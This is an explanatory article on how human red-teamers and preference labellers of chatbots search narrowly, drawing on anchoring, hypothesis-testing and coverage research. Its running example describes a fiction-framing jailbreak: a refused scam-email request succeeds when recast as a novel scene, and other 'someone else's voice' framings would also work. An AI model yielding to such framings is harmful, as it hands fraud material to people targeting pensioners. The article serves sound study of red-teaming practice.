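# Coverage and Bias in Human Red-Teaming and Preference Labelling of AI Outputs

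## How people red-team AI systems and label their outputs

Red-teaming an AI system means deliberately probing it for harmful or faulty behaviour, which developers can then try to fix. Preference labelling means judging which of two AI outputs is better and recording the choice. Developers use these labels to train a system towards the answers people favour. Both jobs grew with large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models accept any text as input and can produce almost any text in reply, so nobody can list the right answers in advance. Developers therefore ask people to search for failures and judge the outputs.

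By the 1960s, the US military used the term "red team" for groups that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, as Feffer, Sinha and colleagues recount in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). Computer security practitioners later adopted the term for teams that act as attackers.

Red-teamers and labellers each see a very small part of what an AI system can produce, and their own ideas help determine which part. An early idea, or a trick that works on the second attempt, could shape everything they look at afterwards.

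### A red-teamer's session

Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners and participants for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025). They report that in most red-teaming exercises on generative AI, organisers gather a group, give it access to the system, invite it to elicit bad behaviour, and analyse the results. Red-teamers mostly elicit this behaviour by writing a prompt, reading the reply and adapting the next prompt, which the researchers call interactive prompting.

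Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 works for *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* and found that the instructions vary a great deal. Some tell people only to make the AI behave badly, while others name a single risk area and break it into subcategories. Only some include worked examples. Suppose a red-teamer, Dana, has two hours with a general-purpose chatbot. Her instructions ask for "any harmful output" and give one example, a chatbot that wrote a scam email. This can narrow her testing from the start, because the only failure she has been shown is fraud. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) notes that the interface also affects which areas testers focus on. A bare chat window, for example, will not lead Dana to test what the system does with a connected email account.

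Next, Dana picks a target. Some organisers ask for a short written plan, as Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues did at the AI company Anthropic for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Dana writes down "scam emails aimed at pensioners". She could have chosen medical advice or insults, and the plan makes her a little less likely to drift to one of those.

Her first prompt asks for the email outright, and the chatbot refuses. She then asks for a scene in a novel in which a con man dictates the email to his nephew, and the chatbot writes it in full, giving her a success within five minutes.

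The red-teamer then has to judge whether the reply is harmful, often without a definition of harm. If she already believes that fictional prompts get past the safeguards, she may count a vague, useless scam email as another success. She may also overlook a different fault in the reply, such as a false statement about how banks refund stolen money, because she is checking only whether the AI wrote the email.

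Dana then decides whether to persist with the same approach or try another. With nearly two hours left, she keeps writing scenes, this time about a romance scam, a fake charity and a false tax demand. In some settings, people tend to return to what has just worked. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026) reports two cyber-defence games in which players chose among six points in a network. After a success, they chose the same point again 36 per cent of the time in one game and 27 per cent in the other, compared with the 17 per cent expected from random choice. After a failure, they did so 13 and 8 per cent of the time. A simple rule of staying after a win and switching after a loss predicts the same pattern, so the result doesn't justify a deeper psychological explanation. Defending a network is also quite different from red-teaming a chatbot.

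Finally, Dana submits a report with her best transcripts under the heading "fiction". If she leaves out the attempts that failed, the organisers cannot tell which areas she tried without success and which she never tried. They may fix the fiction trick and use her con man as the worked example in the next instruction sheet, which may lead the next group to try a similarly narrow range of attacks.

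### From a label to a reward model

A labeller's task is shorter. The labeller reads a prompt and two replies, chooses one reply, and sometimes adds a reason. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) represents the resulting preference label as a prompt, two candidate responses and a binary choice between them.

Developers commonly use many such labels to train a reward model, a model that gives any output a numerical score. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two replies to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

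P(A over B) = exp(s(A)) / [exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B)))]

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the score difference, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability. If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a labeller prefers A. Training then adjusts the model to give the labellers' actual choices a higher probability. In this example, a label for A pushes the two scores slightly further apart, while a label for B pushes them together nearly three times as hard. The push is 0.27 for A and 0.73 for B because its size is one minus the probability the model had assigned to the labeller's choice.

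Reinforcement learning from human feedback then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation instead trains the language model on the same pairs without a separate reward model. Both methods reinforce the qualities that labellers attended to when they compared answers.

Collecting more labels can compensate for carelessness, but not for a habit that most labellers share. Liu and colleagues model carelessness by assuming that a labeller reads some pairs properly and chooses at random on the rest. If labellers in the example above choose at random on half of the pairs, the share preferring A falls from 73 to about 62 per cent, and a reward model fitted to those labels would place the scores about 0.47 apart instead of 1. A still scores higher, and collecting more labels would recover that order. But if most labellers favour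 whichever reply is longer, more labels only reinforce the preference for length in the scores.

In some exercises, the same person writes the prompt and judges the response, which is called author-coupled labelling. In the Anthropic exercise, the person who had written the prompt saw two replies at each turn and chose the more harmful one, and those choices trained a model that scores harmlessness. If Dana works this way, her two hours produce comparisons between scam emails presented as fiction. Her data contain nothing about medical advice, and her view of what counts as a success shapes both the prompts and the labels.

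### What coverage means

Coverage is how much of the relevant range an exercise has examined. In red-teaming, this means which of the possible failures anyone looked for. In labelling, it means which of the qualities that matter in an output (accuracy, completeness, tone, safety and so on) the labeller considered before choosing.

Coverage differs from the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful output. A person can raise the success rate by repeating what works. Suppose Dana makes 40 attempts, all requests for scams framed as fiction, and 30 succeed, a rate of 75 per cent. A colleague spreads 40 attempts over eight kinds of harm and several styles of prompt, and six succeed, a rate of 15 per cent. The organisers learn far more from the colleague's attempts about where the system resists attacks and where it fails.

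Coverage is much harder to quantify because the range of possible harms has no agreed limit. Ganguli and colleagues call it "unknown and unbounded", so any percentage depends on a list of harms that somebody drew up beforehand. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets, and 20 of them described the work as a search through an enormous space of prompts. Several warned that a dataset can appear to cover that space even when many of its prompts differ by only a few words. Nineteen of the 22 worked on single prompts with single replies, which leaves out any failure that develops over a conversation.

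The gap is harder to see in labels, because a label shows that the labeller preferred A but not whether they checked the facts in A or stopped at its friendly opening line. A written reason helps somewhat, but research on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their choice, suggests caution about taking such reasons at face value.

### Three ways an early idea can narrow the work

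*Anchoring* is the influence of an early idea, value or example on later judgement or search. A person can be anchored without having a theory. Dana may have no opinion about where the chatbot is weak and still keep returning to fraud all afternoon because the instruction sheet mentioned a scam email. A labeller is also anchored if they like reply A from its first sentence and then adjust too little when they find an error in the third paragraph.

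*Confirmation-seeking* is looking for, or favouring, evidence that fits an existing belief, such as Dana's belief that fiction defeats the safeguards. It can bias her search, when she avoids prompts that might prove her wrong, and her scoring, when she counts a feeble scam email as a hit.

A person using the *positive test strategy* tests a hypothesis on cases where it predicts the effect will occur. Dana thinks fiction works, so she tries more fiction. This can be sensible, although people often treat it as a bias. When failures are rare, testing where one expects them finds more than testing at random, and each fiction prompt that the chatbot refuses is evidence against Dana's hypothesis.

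The strategy fails when the true rule is wider than the hypothesis. Suppose the chatbot complies whenever a request comes in someone else's voice, whether in a novel, a translation exercise or a training manual for bank staff. Every scene Dana writes will then succeed, but even thirty successes would fit both her narrow rule and the wider one. A single translation exercise could distinguish the two rules, but given her hypothesis, she has no reason to try one.

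Anchoring on the opening examples, misreading replies to fit a favoured theory, and using a positive test strategy can all produce the same run of similar prompts, but they need different remedies. More varied opening examples might weaken an anchor but would do little for someone who misreads replies. A second reader who does not know the theory would help that person more. Someone using a positive test strategy may only need a reminder to try a case where the trick ought to fail.

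### Other reasons for a narrow result

A narrow set of findings is weak evidence of any of these, since at least three ordinary causes produce it too.

One is pay and incentives. If Dana earns a fee per successful attack, it is rational for her to spend two hours trying thirty variations on a con man, and she may know that she is neglecting everything else. Feffer and colleagues' 2024 survey describes crowdsourced testers with limited time who kept probing one risk area because harmful outputs were easy to get there, so areas that were harder to attack may have gone entirely untested. Similarly, Liu and colleagues expect labellers to save effort by choosing at random wherever nobody monitors quality. Checking their work is difficult because two careful people may legitimately disagree about which reply is better.

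Recruitment can also limit what a group covers. Even if each member searches widely by their own standards, the group as a whole may stay narrow. All 22 of the practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had a computer science background, and 15 were doctoral students. Their understanding of the task reflected their training. The two who came from natural language processing saw it as detecting inappropriate content, with harm defined in advance, while the others saw it as a search problem.

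Red-teamers also miss attacks because they lack knowledge. Dana cannot program, so she will not ask for malicious code, however open-minded she is. Lack of knowledge also makes it harder to judge the outputs. When crowdworkers in the Anthropic exercise asked for bomb-making instructions, the researchers were unsure whether those workers could tell a dangerous answer from nonsense.

Dana's log of 40 prompts fits all of these explanations. To show that an early idea narrowed a search, an investigator has to give comparable people different opening examples, with the same pay and time, and see whether their searches diverge. Records of real exercises seldom allow this comparison because pay, people, knowledge and instructions all differ from one exercise to the next.

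### Who does the work in 2026

Red-teamers include crowdworkers on short paid tasks, contractors, licensed professionals, security specialists and members of the public. In the cases the 2024 survey covered, crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the expert exercises ran for six or seven months. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, volunteers looked for 21 kinds of flaw in models from eight developers. Developers can get preference labels from data companies such as Scale AI, Appen and Outlier.

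Much red-teaming is now automated. Of the 228 works in the 2026 review by Feffer and colleagues, 190 describe automated methods and 38 describe manual ones, though publication counts are a poor measure of hours worked. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) describes a typical automated method, in which one AI model repeatedly rewrites a set of starting prompts to attack another. Developers combine the approaches. Anthropic's June 2026 report on its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models gives results from internal and external red-teaming of the cyber safeguards, alongside a range of other cyber evaluations.

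When red-teaming is automated, people still write the instructions that tell the attacking model what to look for, and *PersonaTeaming* notes that current methods tend to stay within predefined risk categories and attack styles. If Dana's employer gives an automated attacker her con man as its starting prompt, it can produce ten thousand scam emails framed as fiction overnight.

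## What psychology experiments show about early hypotheses and anchors

In a laboratory, researchers can give everyone the same task, time and pay, then observe how an early idea affects their search. The tasks are far simpler than red-teaming a chatbot, but most have a known answer, so researchers can tell exactly what each person missed.

### The 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule. The students tried to discover the rule by writing down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each choice, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. They kept a written record, so they had nothing to memorise. He asked them to announce a rule only when they were highly confident.

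The rule was that the numbers increase. Most students began with a narrower guess, such as "numbers increasing by two", and tried sets like 8, 10, 12. Every set that increases by two also fits the actual rule, so they could have kept hearing "yes" forever without finding their mistake. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have revealed it immediately.

Six students announced the right rule on their first attempt, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. On average, the six who were right had tried eight sets before announcing, and the 22 who were wrong had tried fewer than four. Fifteen of those 22 had not tried any set that conflicted with a reason they had already written down.

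Students also tended to keep their first ideas. In 18 of the 22 cases, the student's reason for choosing the first set reappeared in the first rule they announced. After Wason told students that a rule was wrong, the next set they tried still fitted it in 16 of 31 cases. A few students reworded the rejected rule and seemed to think they had a new one. One said that the middle number was the average of the other two, and then that adding the gap between the first two numbers to the second gave the third, which is the same rule. She gave up after 45 minutes. A red-teamer could make the same mistake by counting "a scene in a novel" and "a scene in a film script" as two kinds of attack.

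Wason's results allow a milder reading than his conclusion that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs on a task that doesn't look scientific. Of the 13 students who announced only one wrong rule, ten got it right on their next attempt, so they could search more widely once they knew they had to. Wason suggested that number puzzles in which only one continuation counts as correct might have led students to expect a single answer. The opening example he chose, 2, 4, 6, also readily suggests a rule that is too narrow. Every student saw that example, so the experiment can't show how they would have searched after a different one.

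Other researchers have repeatedly found the same preference for expected cases, but they disagree about what to call it. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, for example, offers explanations other than confirmation bias for how people behave on Wason's task.

### Why testing the expected cases often makes sense

*Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) is the most influential defence of Wason's students. It points out that "seeking disconfirmation" can mean testing cases where the hypothesis predicts nothing will happen, or testing the cases most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong. In Wason's task these were the same cases, because everything that fit the students' guess also fit the true rule.

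With other rules, a test that fits the student's guess can show that the guess is wrong. If the true rule had been "three even numbers", a student who guessed "increasing by two" and tried 1, 3, 5 would have heard "no" and learned of the error. If the true rule had been "consecutive even numbers", only tests that fit the guess could have exposed the error.

People usually don't know in advance how a hypothesis and the truth overlap. Klayman and Ha showed that people can still work out which kind of test is more likely to reveal a mistake if they have rough estimates of how common the phenomenon is and how much the hypothesis covers.

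As a red-teaming example, suppose a chatbot fails on 5 per cent of a list of 10,000 possible prompts. Dana, the red-teamer with the scam emails, has a hypothesis about where it fails, which also covers 5 per cent of the list. The two groups overlap on 3 per cent of the list.

| | Chatbot fails | Chatbot behaves well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside Dana's hypothesis | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Outside it | 200 | 9,300 | 9,500 |

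Write F for the prompts that produce a failure and H for the prompts that Dana's hypothesis names. Klayman and Ha's formulas then give the chance that each kind of test, with a prompt drawn at random, will expose an error in the hypothesis:

Inside: P(no failure, given H) = 1 − P(F and H) / P(H) = 1 − 0.03 / 0.05 = 40%

Outside: P(failure, given not H) = [P(F) − P(F and H)] / [1 − P(H)] = 0.02 / 0.95 ≈ 2.1%

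To find out whether her hypothesis is right, Dana should test cases inside it. Each test there has a 40 per cent chance of contradicting the hypothesis, 19 times the chance outside. When the hypothesis and the failures each fill the same share of the space, p, this ratio is (1 − p) / p, so the advantage of testing inside grows as failures become rarer.

The advantage holds even when the results are somewhat noisy. A chatbot may refuse a prompt on Monday and answer it on Tuesday, so one refusal doesn't refute Dana's idea. Klayman and Ha extended their analysis to cases like this, where even the best possible hypothesis is sometimes wrong. The same kind of test is still the better choice as long as those errors are about equally common inside and outside.

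Dana's employer, however, wants to know where the chatbot fails, and 200 of the 500 failing prompts lie outside her hypothesis. That is 40 per cent of all the failures, and she could test every prompt inside without meeting one of them. *A good way to check a hypothesis can be a poor way to cover a space.*

Testing outside is slow and makes Dana's record look worse. A hundred random tests inside would produce about 60 failures, and a hundred outside about two, so her attack success rate would fall from 60 per cent to about 2. She would need 48 tests outside, on average, to find her first failure, and 141 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the 200 failures outside are of four equally common kinds, she would need an average of 190 tests to find one of a particular kind.

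Paying red-teamers a bounty for every harmful output can make this worse, because it rewards each success. Klayman and Ha cite several experiments suggesting that people concentrate more on cases they expect to succeed when they earn a reward for each success than when only the final discovery of the rule counts.

Dana's choice should depend on which mistake is worse. Klayman and Ha give the example of an employer who mainly fears hiring someone incompetent, and so should check the candidates judged competent. They contrast this with a doctor facing a serious infectious disease, who should worry about missed cases among people who tested negative. Red-teaming for severe harms is closer to the doctor's position, which is a reason for Dana to search outside her hypothesis, even though that is slow.

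The formulas also suggest a more efficient way to find what a hypothesis leaves out, which is to start from known failures and check whether the hypothesis would have predicted them. In the example, Dana's hypothesis would miss 40 per cent of all failures, so she would need to check only two or three to expect to find one it misses. These failures have to come from another source, such as user complaints or another team's log, because she collected her own log by looking where her hypothesis predicted failures.

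All this assumes that the hypothesis is about as broad as the true weakness. Suppose Dana's hypothesis covers only 1 per cent of the prompts, all of them failures, while the true weakness covers 5 per cent. Like Wason's students, she can then discover her error only by testing prompts outside her hypothesis, and a random one will reveal it about 4 per cent of the time. A red-teamer whose predicted failures all occur should therefore suspect that the hypothesis is too narrow.

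One variation on Wason's task greatly improved people's success without asking them to look for counterexamples. In a 1980 experiment that Klayman and Ha describe, Tweney and colleagues labelled each set of numbers "DAX" if the numbers increased and "MED" if they didn't, instead of telling people whether the set fit the rule. People then treated DAX and MED as two separate rules and tested the cases they expected to fit each one. Dana could do the equivalent by writing down a second hypothesis about where the chatbot reliably behaves well, and testing that too.

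### When positive testing is close to the best strategy

Klayman and Ha's analysis covers one hypothesis at a time. Navarro and Perfors (2011), in *Hypothesis Generation, Sparse Categories, and the Positive Test Strategy*, asked what someone should do when many rules are possible but only a few come to mind.

Take a learner facing 32 equally plausible rules, exactly one of which is true. The best test is an example that fits 16 of them, because either answer then eliminates half the list. An example that fits only one rule will usually eliminate just that rule. Navarro and Perfors measure the uncertainty that is likely to remain after a test. In bits, where each bit is worth one perfect halving of the list, their formula is

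Expected uncertainty = (y log₂ y + n log₂ n) / N

Here N is the number of rules still possible, y is the number that the example fits, and n is the number that it doesn't. With 32 rules, the learner starts with 5 bits of uncertainty. The even split reduces this to 4 bits, while the example that fits one rule reduces it only to about 4.8.

To find an example that fits 16 of the 32 rules, an even split, the learner has to know all of them. Suppose the learner can think of only one, and that each rule covers 10 per cent of the possible examples. An example chosen at random would fit about three rules. An example chosen to fit the rule the learner has in mind would fit that one plus, on average, a tenth of the other 31, so about four. This is still far from 16, but it is closer than a random example gets, and the learner does not need to know the other rules.

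Navarro and Perfors conclude that positive testing is near-optimal if the learner can't bring all the possible rules to mind and the rules are *sparse*, meaning that on average each covers less than half of the possible examples. The result also holds when rules have exceptions. The advantage shrinks as more of the remaining rules become explicit, and once they are all explicit, the best test is one that fits half of them. A red-team leader who has written out eight suspected explanations for a single failure should therefore choose prompts that fit about four of them, rather than keep testing a favourite.

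Navarro and Perfors' result only partly supports Dana's strategy. Their learner is trying to identify one true rule, whereas a chatbot can have dozens of unrelated weaknesses, and finding the exact rule behind one of them reveals little about the rest. They also assume that the rules the learner considers are a roughly random selection of the plausible ones. Dana's are not, because her first idea came from an instruction sheet that mentioned a scam email.

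Positive testing alone, then, does not show bias in Wason's students or in a red-teamer. A stronger case would need evidence that people misread results that count against their hypothesis, or that they keep using positive tests when conditions no longer favour them, as more than half of the attempts after a rejected rule suggest.

### Starting from an arbitrary number

In anchoring experiments, people usually make an estimate instead of carrying out a search. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the best-known example. The researchers spun a wheel in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45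 per cent among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

People can also supply the anchor themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 in the group that saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 in the group that saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from there, so the group with the larger partial result gave higher estimates, but both groups adjusted far too little. The closest parallel in red-teaming is a tester who starts from their own first success rather than from anything in the instructions.

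The basic effect has held up well. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, puts the average difference at about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large by psychology's usual standards and remains large after correction for publication bias. The results vary widely, though. The effect is smaller, and may vanish, when the number is random, concerns a different dimension from the estimate, or is merely in view. It is also smaller in studies that offer incentives or try to reduce the bias, which fits poorly with the 1974 finding about payment.

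The weaker effect of random numbers matters for red-teaming because organisers choose the worked example in an instruction sheet, and Dana may reasonably take it as a hint about what they want. Such an example should have more influence than a number from a wheel of fortune, but that influence is also harder to call a mistake.

*Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* found, across 11 preregistered experiments with 3,552 adults, that anchoring effects were larger when people's judgements were less precise, such as when they estimated larger numbers of dots. If the same holds for judgements of harm, a labeller without a clear definition should be easier to anchor than one with precise criteria.

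Warning people about anchoring seems to do little to reduce it. In *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, researchers explained the effect to participants and asked them to resist it, but still found anchoring on 14 of 18 questions. In *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, Röseler, Bögler and colleagues also report that forewarning made no difference. Organisers can't easily screen for resistant people either, because all four scores of individual susceptibility in the first study were unreliable.

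### The unsettled explanation of anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, proposed that anchoring works through selective recall. A person asked whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles considers the possibility that it is about that long. This is a positive test, which connects anchoring to Wason's task, and it brings to mind facts that would fit, such as the distance from the north of the United States to the south. An anchor of 200 miles would bring to mind only the state of Louisiana. When the person then estimates the length, the facts already brought to mind are the easiest to recall, so the estimate ends up too close to the anchor.

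In one experiment, 32 students answered questions about either the Brandenburg Gate or Cologne Cathedral. Some, for example, first judged whether the gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres, while others compared it with 25 metres. Half of the students then estimated the same dimension, and the other half estimated a different one, such as the gate's width after a question about its height. If the number alone caused the effect, changing the dimension shouldn't have mattered. When the dimension stayed the same, the high and low anchors produced estimates 1.75 standard deviations apart. When it changed, the gap was only 0.24. The result fits selective recall, though each of the four conditions had only about eight students.

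Four studies in *Hypothesis-Consistent Testing and Semantic Priming in the Anchoring Paradigm* (1999) also supported the selective recall account. But in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) could not reproduce one of the account's main findings. In *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*, another researcher asked people, after the comparison, to name an example from the category in question. If an anchor brings matching facts to mind, a high anchor should lead people to name larger examples, but the study found no such effect.

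Recent evidence has not supported the older explanation either, which is that people adjust away from an anchor step by step. If they do, people with less time should end up closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 participants and found no effect of time in any of them. In the first study, people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that was half or twice the true figure. High hints raised the estimates by an average of 1,567 kilometres, with or without a time limit. People with the limit answered in about half the time but did not report feeling more hurried, so this was a weak test of time pressure. In two of the other studies, which used less conventional ways of answering, the anchoring effect disappeared.

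The anchoring effect is therefore reliable, but there is no reliable theory of it to guide efforts to protect red-teamers. If selective recall explains the effect, asking people to think of reasons the anchor might be wrong should help, and if adjustment explains it, giving them more time should help. Both explanations have failed tests, so each remedy needs its own evidence.

### Software testers

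Testing software resembles red-teaming much more than guessing at numbers does. Testers can choose *positive tests*, which give a program input it should handle according to its specification, or *negative tests*, which give it input it should reject. For an age field on a form, a tester might enter 34 as a positive test and −2 or "banana" as a negative test.

Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues (1994), in *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective*, asked people with different levels of expertise to test programs. They varied how complete the specification was and whether the program contained visible errors. Testers favoured positive tests throughout, but less so when they had more expertise or a fuller specification. The effect of the specification suggests that the imbalance was partly due to a lack of information. People test what the specification mentions, and a fuller one mentions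 more kinds of bad input.

In a 2010 study, Calikli and Bener gave versions of Wason's tasks to 36 employees of a European telecommunications company and 28 graduate students in computer engineering. Skill in logical reasoning and hypothesis testing predicted who did well, but experience in software development or testing did not. Employees who showed more confirmation bias tended to have worked on code with more defects. This is only a correlation. People who reason poorly about number rules may write worse code for other reasons, and some parts of a telecommunications system are harder to get right.

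A software tester who favours positive tests assumes that the program works, and so finds too few faults. In red-teaming, Dana assumes that the chatbot fails, so the same habit leads her to find many faults, nearly all of one kind. An organiser would notice how few faults the tester reported more easily than how similar Dana's were.

### Designers who see an example first

In *Design Fixation* (1991), Jansson and Smith asked engineering students for as many designs as possible for problems such as a bicycle rack for a car or a spill-proof coffee cup. They showed an example design first to some students but not others, which is almost exactly the comparison a red-team organiser would want. Students who had seen the example produced about as many designs as the others, but more of these shared its features, including its flaws. The coffee cup instructions ruled out straws and mouthpieces, but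 the example broke that rule, and students who had seen it were more likely to break it too. Jansson and Smith also found fixation among professional engineers.

The students may have thought that the example showed what the researchers wanted, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In 1993, Smith, Ward and Schumacher showed people examples and asked them to invent toys and imaginary animals. Even when told to make their ideas as different as possible from the examples, people still used features of the examples.

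The effect isn't the same for everyone. Purcell and Gero (1996), in *Design and Other Types of Fixation*, found it among mechanical engineering students. Industrial design students didn't show it in its usual form, but seemed fixated on being different. Training may contribute to this difference, since industrial designers learn to value novelty.

These experiments are more relevant than the wheel of fortune to the use of a worked example in red-teaming instructions, because people had to produce their own ideas. They also show why counting outputs can mislead, since students who saw an example produced no fewer ideas than those who didn't.

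### The gorilla in the data

A hypothesis can also affect what people notice in results they already have. Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A Hypothesis Is a Liability*, gave students invented data on the body mass index and daily step count of 1,786 men and women. One group had to check three hypotheses, including whether men and women differed in average steps, and say whether they could conclude anything else. The other group only had to say what they concluded from the data. When plotted, the points formed a picture of a gorilla waving.

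Nine of the 14 students without a hypothesis found the gorilla, compared with five of the 19 who had hypotheses to check. The experiment was small, and if one more student in the first group had missed the gorilla, the difference would not have reached the usual threshold of statistical significance.

Another possible explanation is that the students with three hypotheses had less time or reason to draw a plot. They had three calculations to do, and none required one. A third group with equally laborious work but no hypothesis would have helped to separate this explanation from blindness. Felin, Koenderink and colleagues disputed the broader conclusion in a 2021 reply, *The Data-Hypothesis Relationship*. They argued that data mean nothing without a prior question or expectation, so nobody looks at data without a hypothesis. On that view, the students who found the gorilla also had a question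 in mind, but a looser one.

Even the modest explanation matters for a red-teamer. Dana may overlook the false statement about bank refunds, much as some participants missed the gorilla, but she might find it if someone gave her the same transcript and asked only what was wrong with it.

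## What records of real red-teaming exercises show about coverage

Unlike Wason's number task, a real red-teaming exercise has no known answer. Its record shows what the red-teamers tried and found, but readers have to infer what the red-teamers missed.

### Measuring what people tried

The simplest way for an organiser to measure coverage is to list harm categories, tag each attempt by category, and count the categories with at least one attempt. This can overstate coverage, because medical advice counts as covered whether it received one prompt or 500.

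Researchers can also use software to find the groups. A model converts each conversation into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar conversations get similar numbers. An algorithm then sorts similar conversations into clusters, and people read some of each cluster and name it. This avoids a fixed list of harms, but someone still has to choose the number of clusters, and software that groups by subject can overlook technique. If Dana used her scene-in-a-novel trick to request eight kinds of harm, the software would split her one method of attack across eight clusters.

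Neither count reflects how unevenly people spread their attempts. The effective number of clusters does:

Effective number = 1 / Σp²

Here p is each cluster's share of the attempts, and Σp² is roughly the chance that two attempts picked at random belong to the same cluster. Eight equal clusters give an effective number of 8. If one cluster holds half of the attempts and five others hold a tenth each, the sum is 0.25 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.30. The effective number is then 1/0.30, or about 3.3, although the attempts cover six clusters. The measure does not depend on which clusters are covered, so two exercises can both score 8 without sharing a cluster.

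### Estimating what they missed

The Good-Turing estimate uses the findings themselves to judge what remains unseen. I. J. Good published it in 1953, and it also carries Alan Turing's name. Ecologists use it to estimate how often they will meet a new species, and *STADS* (2018) treats software testing as the same kind of problem. For red-teaming, the formula is

Chance that the next finding is of a new kind ≈ findings whose kind appears exactly once / all findings

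If a team has 200 findings and 30 of them are the only one of their kind, the estimated chance that the next finding will be of a new kind is 30 in 200, or 15 per cent. Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024) explain the reasoning in *Just Wing It*. If the team sets one finding aside and looks for its kind among the other 199, the kind will be missing only when the finding is one of the 30. Doing this for every finding imitates drawing a new one 200 times, with 30 of those draws being of a new kind.

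The Good-Turing estimate works if each finding is an independent draw. Red-teamers who build on their last success break that condition, and the estimate can be very wrong. Pananjady and colleagues demonstrate this with a "sticky" process, which usually repeats its last result. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 equally common kinds of failure. After each finding, Dana stays with the same kind 90 per cent of the time and otherwise jumps to a kind at random. After 200 findings she will have seen about 21 kinds, so a kind drawn at random would have a 98 per cent chance of being new. Good-Turing estimates that chance as the share of findings whose kind appears only once in her log. A kind appears only once if she jumps to it and then immediately jumps away, which happens about 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of the time. The estimate is therefore about 1 per cent, and her employer might conclude that she has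 nearly finished.

*Just Wing It* corrects for this by leaving out a window of findings just before and after each one, then checking whether the same kind of finding appears anywhere else in the sequence. If the window is long enough for Dana to have moved on to another kind of failure, nearly all her findings will look new, and the estimate will rise close to the true figure. This correction assumes that her habits stay the same and that she could eventually reach every kind of failure. If it never occurs to her to ask for computer code, the estimate won't account for failures in code, however long the window is.

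*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) shows how to make a dependable estimate of the chance that the next task will reveal a new kind of failure. The method also addresses the risk that a developer who checks the estimate after every test will stop during a lucky run. In it, an imaginary gambler bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below, say, 10 per cent. With a moderate bet, each test without a new failure multiplies the gambler's money by 1.05, and each test with one multiplies it by 0.55. If the true chance were exactly 10 per cent, the gains and losses would cancel on average. A gambler who turns £1 into £20 is therefore either very lucky or right, and the developer can stop. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting points.

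Li and colleagues tried this on records of real coding sessions with AI agents, using 538 kinds of failure. At most about a fifth of the sessions contained any failure. Even so, they needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the next one had less than a 10 per cent chance of showing a new kind of failure.

Their guarantee holds only if the tasks are a random sample of what users will ask for, or if the developer knows how the odds of picking each task differ from real use. With human red-teamers, those odds are unknown. Even Dana doesn't know how likely she was to ask about scam emails. Organisers could partly solve this by drawing a fixed share of the assignments at random from real use and using only those to make the estimate.

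### Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022

Ganguli and colleagues documented their exercise in unusual detail, though the models they tested are far weaker than those of 2026. They recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 attacks. About 50 workers made about 80 per cent of the attacks, or roughly 620 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. Applying the effective-number formula to people instead of clusters gives an effective number of at most 77 workers. The researchers checked that the most prolific workers did not drive their main results, but those results concern how hard each model was to attack, so the check provides little evidence about the range of attacks.

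Fifty people can still search widely, and parts of the design encouraged them to. Each paid task consisted of five conversations, typically on five different topics, and workers wrote a short plan before each attack. Workers received instructions to be creative, with a brief list of example topics.

Some workers nevertheless relied on fill-in-the-blank templates, such as "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y". With 20 groups of people and 26 letters, this template produces 520 attacks, which would probably all fall into one or two clusters. Ganguli and colleagues attribute the use of templates to how workers were paid. Workers on Mechanical Turk, the main recruitment platform, earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so those who worked faster earned more per hour.

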